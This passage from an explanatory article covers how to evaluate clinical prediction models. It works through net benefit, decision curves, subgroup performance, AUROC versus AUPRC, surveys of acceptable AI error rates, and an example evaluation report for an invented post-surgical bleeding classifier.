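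Net benefit combines true and false alarms in one number, using an explicit judgement of how much each is worth. Let t be the predicted risk at which a clinician would be undecided about whether to act. At that risk, the expected gain from acting on a real event, t × gain, equals the expected harm from acting on a false alarm, (1 − t) × harm. A false alarm therefore does t ÷ (1 − t) times as much harm as a true alarm does good. For N patients,

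net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

If the surgical team considers one detected bleed worth nine unnecessary bedside checks, t is 10% and each false alarm costs one ninth of a bleed. The classifier's net benefit is

80 ÷ 10,000 − (99 ÷ 10,000) × 1/9 = 0.0080 − 0.0011 = 0.0069

This is as good as finding 69 bleeds among 10,000 patients with no false alarms. A perfect classifier would score 0.0100, and one that never raised an alarm would score zero. One that flagged every patient would score −0.1, because its 9,900 false alarms would subtract as much from the score as 1,100 detected bleeds would add.

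Flagging everyone is a harder baseline to beat when the event is common. In Van Calster and colleagues' example of 894 women with ovarian tumours, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443 at a 10% threshold, calculated from the published counts, compared with 0.428 for operating on every woman.

People may disagree about t, so evaluators often calculate net benefit over a range of values and plot the result as a decision curve. The bleeding classifier's net benefit would be 0.0075 if detecting one bleed were worth 19 unnecessary checks, and 0.0055 if it were worth four. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, recommends choosing models by their average net benefit over the range of thresholds that clinicians would consider.

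Overall net benefit can hide poor performance in a subgroup, just as overall recall can. Suppose 2,000 of the patients take beta-blockers and 20 of the 99 false alarms occur among them. Net benefit is then 0.0009 in this group and 0.0084 in everyone else, although the best possible score is 0.0100 in both. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* describes a fairness measure based on calculating net benefit separately for each group. The researchers warn that attempts to make algorithms fairer often worsen results for groups the algorithms already served well.

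### The measures compared

The next table shows how two changes affect five measures. In the middle column, the classifier scores bleeds in patients on beta-blockers no higher than event-free patients, so it misses nearly all of those bleeds. In the last column, bleeding is ten times rarer, but recall and specificity stay the same.

| | As described | Beta-blocker bleeds score at random | Bleeding ten times rarer |
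|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at the fixed threshold | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Precision | 45% | 43% | 7% |
| False alarms per 1,000 patient-days | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Net benefit (t = 10%) | 0.0069 | 0.0065 | −0.0003 |

When the classifier misses nearly all the bleeds in patients on beta-blockers, only recall for that subgroup makes the problem obvious. Most of the other measures barely change, and an AUROC of 0.89 would still look good in an abstract.

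Precision and net benefit are the two measures that change when bleeding becomes rarer. Net benefit is above zero only when precision exceeds t, so it turns negative here, where precision is 7% and t is 10%. If half the test patients had bled, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of 99%. Cabitza and colleagues suggest measuring recall and specificity on a representative sample, then calculating the results for each plausible prevalence.

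The false alarm rate per patient-day is the easiest figure for a ward manager to use. At 2.5 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days, a ward with 25 occupied beds would have one false alarm every 16 days on average. The rate depends on how evaluators merge repeated alarms, so a report has to state that rule.

### The dispute over precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues recommend the area under this curve (AUPRC) for rare events in their 2025 review, *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*. They argue that AUROC can stay high while a model does poorly on the rare class, because true negatives dominate the data. AUPRC leaves out true negatives, so it reflects the false alarms that a high AUROC can hide. In their example, where 5% of cases have the disease, a model with an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUPRC of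 only 0.58.

They are right that a reader can mistake a high AUROC for a sign of few false alarms, but their claim that true negatives inflate AUROC is misleading. Adding ten times as many event-free patients of the same kind leaves AUROC unchanged, as the table shows, while AUPRC falls. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC from a hospital where 5% of patients have the event is not comparable with one from a hospital where 1% do.

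The two areas also reward different improvements. To calculate either one, set the threshold at the score of each event in turn. AUROC is the average specificity at those thresholds, and AUPRC is the average precision. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who have the event come second and eighth. Moving either of them up one place corrects one mistake:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
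| Events ranked 2nd and 8th | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| The 2nd moves up to 1st | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The 8th moves up to 7th | 0.63 | 0.39 |

AUROC rises equally in both cases. AUPRC rises 14 times as much when the patient who was already near the top moves up. This emphasis on the top of the ranking is useful if staff can look only at the first few names on a list. But AUPRC is a poor guide for a developer who wants to stop missing atypical patients, because these patients tend to rank low and moving them up hardly raises the score. The same emphasis explains McDermott and colleagues' finding that AUPRC can favour groups in which the event is more common.

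Cabitza and colleagues raise another objection to AUROC: it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. AUPRC does too. For a safety decision, reporting recall and false alarms at the threshold the hospital will use matters more than choosing between AUROC and AUPRC. A report that includes AUPRC should give the prevalence next to it.

### Who sets the acceptable miss rate

The value of t is a judgement about harm, and data about the model cannot supply it. Cabitza and colleagues write that thresholds "reflect values and have ethical implications". Developers largely set the performance targets, and it is often unclear whether they considered what doctors and patients want.

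Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, asked both groups. In 2025 they posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks, together with how well people currently perform them, and asked how many cases an AI system should be allowed to miss or to refer unnecessarily. One task was deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care:

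| | Nurse | Physicians' requirement for AI | Public's requirement for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, per 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Unnecessary referrals, per 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded more of AI than of people in the other two tasks, judging sore throats and detecting heart attacks on an ECG. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Respondents saw the figures for human performance before answering, which may have influenced their answers.

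No test can prove that a system meets the public's standard of zero misses. A system that catches all 300 emergencies in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. A useless system can also easily achieve zero misses. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that a developer can "just make it say that everyone is sick".

The survey set separate limits for the two kinds of error, so it does not show how many unnecessary referrals people would accept to avoid one more missed emergency. Evaluators need that ratio to calculate net benefit. A follow-up survey could measure it directly.

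Smaller surveys also found high expectations of AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a poll of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department, who would accept errors in 6.8% of knee osteoarthritis reports written by AI and 11.3% of those written by humans. The sample was small and included secretaries, and the disease is seldom urgent. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted an AI system's error rate to match that of the best dermatologist.

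There is a case for a lower standard because, as *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* acknowledges, a moderately accurate system can still help by saving work or reaching patients who would otherwise get no care. The system should then be compared with the care those patients would receive without it, which may be much worse than an experienced nurse's.

### An example report

The next table shows results for the invented bleeding classifier. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes before staff start treatment. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

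| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main test | 10,000 consecutive admissions at two hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Hard-case set | 60 bleeds in patients on beta-blockers and 60 similar patients without bleeding, from other hospitals, chosen without using the classifier |
| Labelling | Two surgeons, working independently and without seeing the scores; a third settled disagreements |
| Records read in the main test | All 700 with an alarm or signs of bleeding such as a transfusion or repeat operation, and a random 1,000 of the other 9,300 |
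| Bleeds found in the random 1,000 | None, so the 8,300 unread records could contain up to about 25 |
| Threshold | Predicted risk of 10%, fixed on earlier patients; surgeons, nurses and patients judged one bleed worth nine unnecessary checks |
| Recall, main test | 80 of 100: 80% (71% to 87%) |
| Recall, no beta-blocker | 76 of 80: 95% (88% to 99%) |
| Recall, beta-blocker | 4 of 20: 20% (6% to 44%) |
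| Precision, main test | 80 of 179: 45% (37% to 52%) |
| False alarms, main test | 99 in 40,000 patient-days: 2.5 per 1,000 |
| Net benefit, main test | 0.0069 |
| Recall, hard-case set | 15 of 60: 25% (15% to 38%) |
| False alarms, hard-case set | 6 of 60: 10% (4% to 21%) |
| Missed bleeds, main test | 20, of which three led to death or emergency surgery |

The row on unread records matters because the classifier missed any bleeds in those records, since the surgeons read every record with an alarm. If there were 25 such bleeds, recall would be 80 of 125, or 64%, which is below the published interval. That interval covers only chance variation among the bleeds that the surgeons found.

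The report then describes each of the three most harmful misses:

| Patient | Outcome | Highest score before treatment | Reviewers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 71, hip replacement, on a beta-blocker | Died | 3% | Pulse stayed at 76 while blood pressure fell |
| Woman, 64, bowel surgery, on a beta-blocker | Emergency surgery | 6% | Steady pulse; a blood result arrived four hours late |
| Woman, 29, spleen removal, no beta-blocker | Emergency surgery | 8% | Blood pressure stayed normal until just before she collapsed |

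These descriptions suggest different remedies. A threshold of 8% would have caught the third patient but caused more false alarms. Catching the first would have required a threshold of 3%, so it would make more sense to give the classifier the patient's list of medicines. A hospital can also use the table without changing the classifier, for instance by having nurses check patients on beta-blockers more often.

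### Objections to hard-set recall as a headline

A headline recall of 25% would mislead readers about this classifier, just as its accuracy of 98.8% would. The hard-case set has only 60 bleeds, so the true recall for such patients could easily be 15% or 38%. Recall also depends on how difficult the evaluators choose to make the set. If half of the 60 bleeds had been in patients without beta-blockers, the same classifier's recall would have been about 60%. Two manufacturers could therefore publish recall figures from their own hard-case sets that aren't comparable.

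A headline figure also gives developers a reason to lower the threshold. In the opening example, lowering it enough to catch the typical patient on a beta-blocker would raise the number of false alarms from 99 to about 1,980. Even if the classifier then found all 100 bleeds, its net benefit would be −0.0120, which is worse than having no alarm, without counting alarm fatigue.

These are good reasons not to publish hard-set recall alone, but they don't justify leaving it out. Without it, readers would have only the main test's 20 bleeds in patients on beta-blockers, and a developer could dismiss the low recall as bad luck. Norén and colleagues warn about test sets that lack difficult events and about those in which events are unrealistically common. A hard-case set addresses the first problem, and an ordinary sample addresses the second.

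Reports should therefore give the two figures together, with their denominators and the false alarms at the same threshold. Buyers comparing two products should test them on the same hard cases, with each threshold set to give the same number of false alarms on ordinary patients, so that neither product looks better just because it raises more alarms. For the bleeding classifier, the abstract could report 80 of 100 bleeds found in consecutive patients and 15 of 60 in a set chosen for difficulty, with 2.5 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days.
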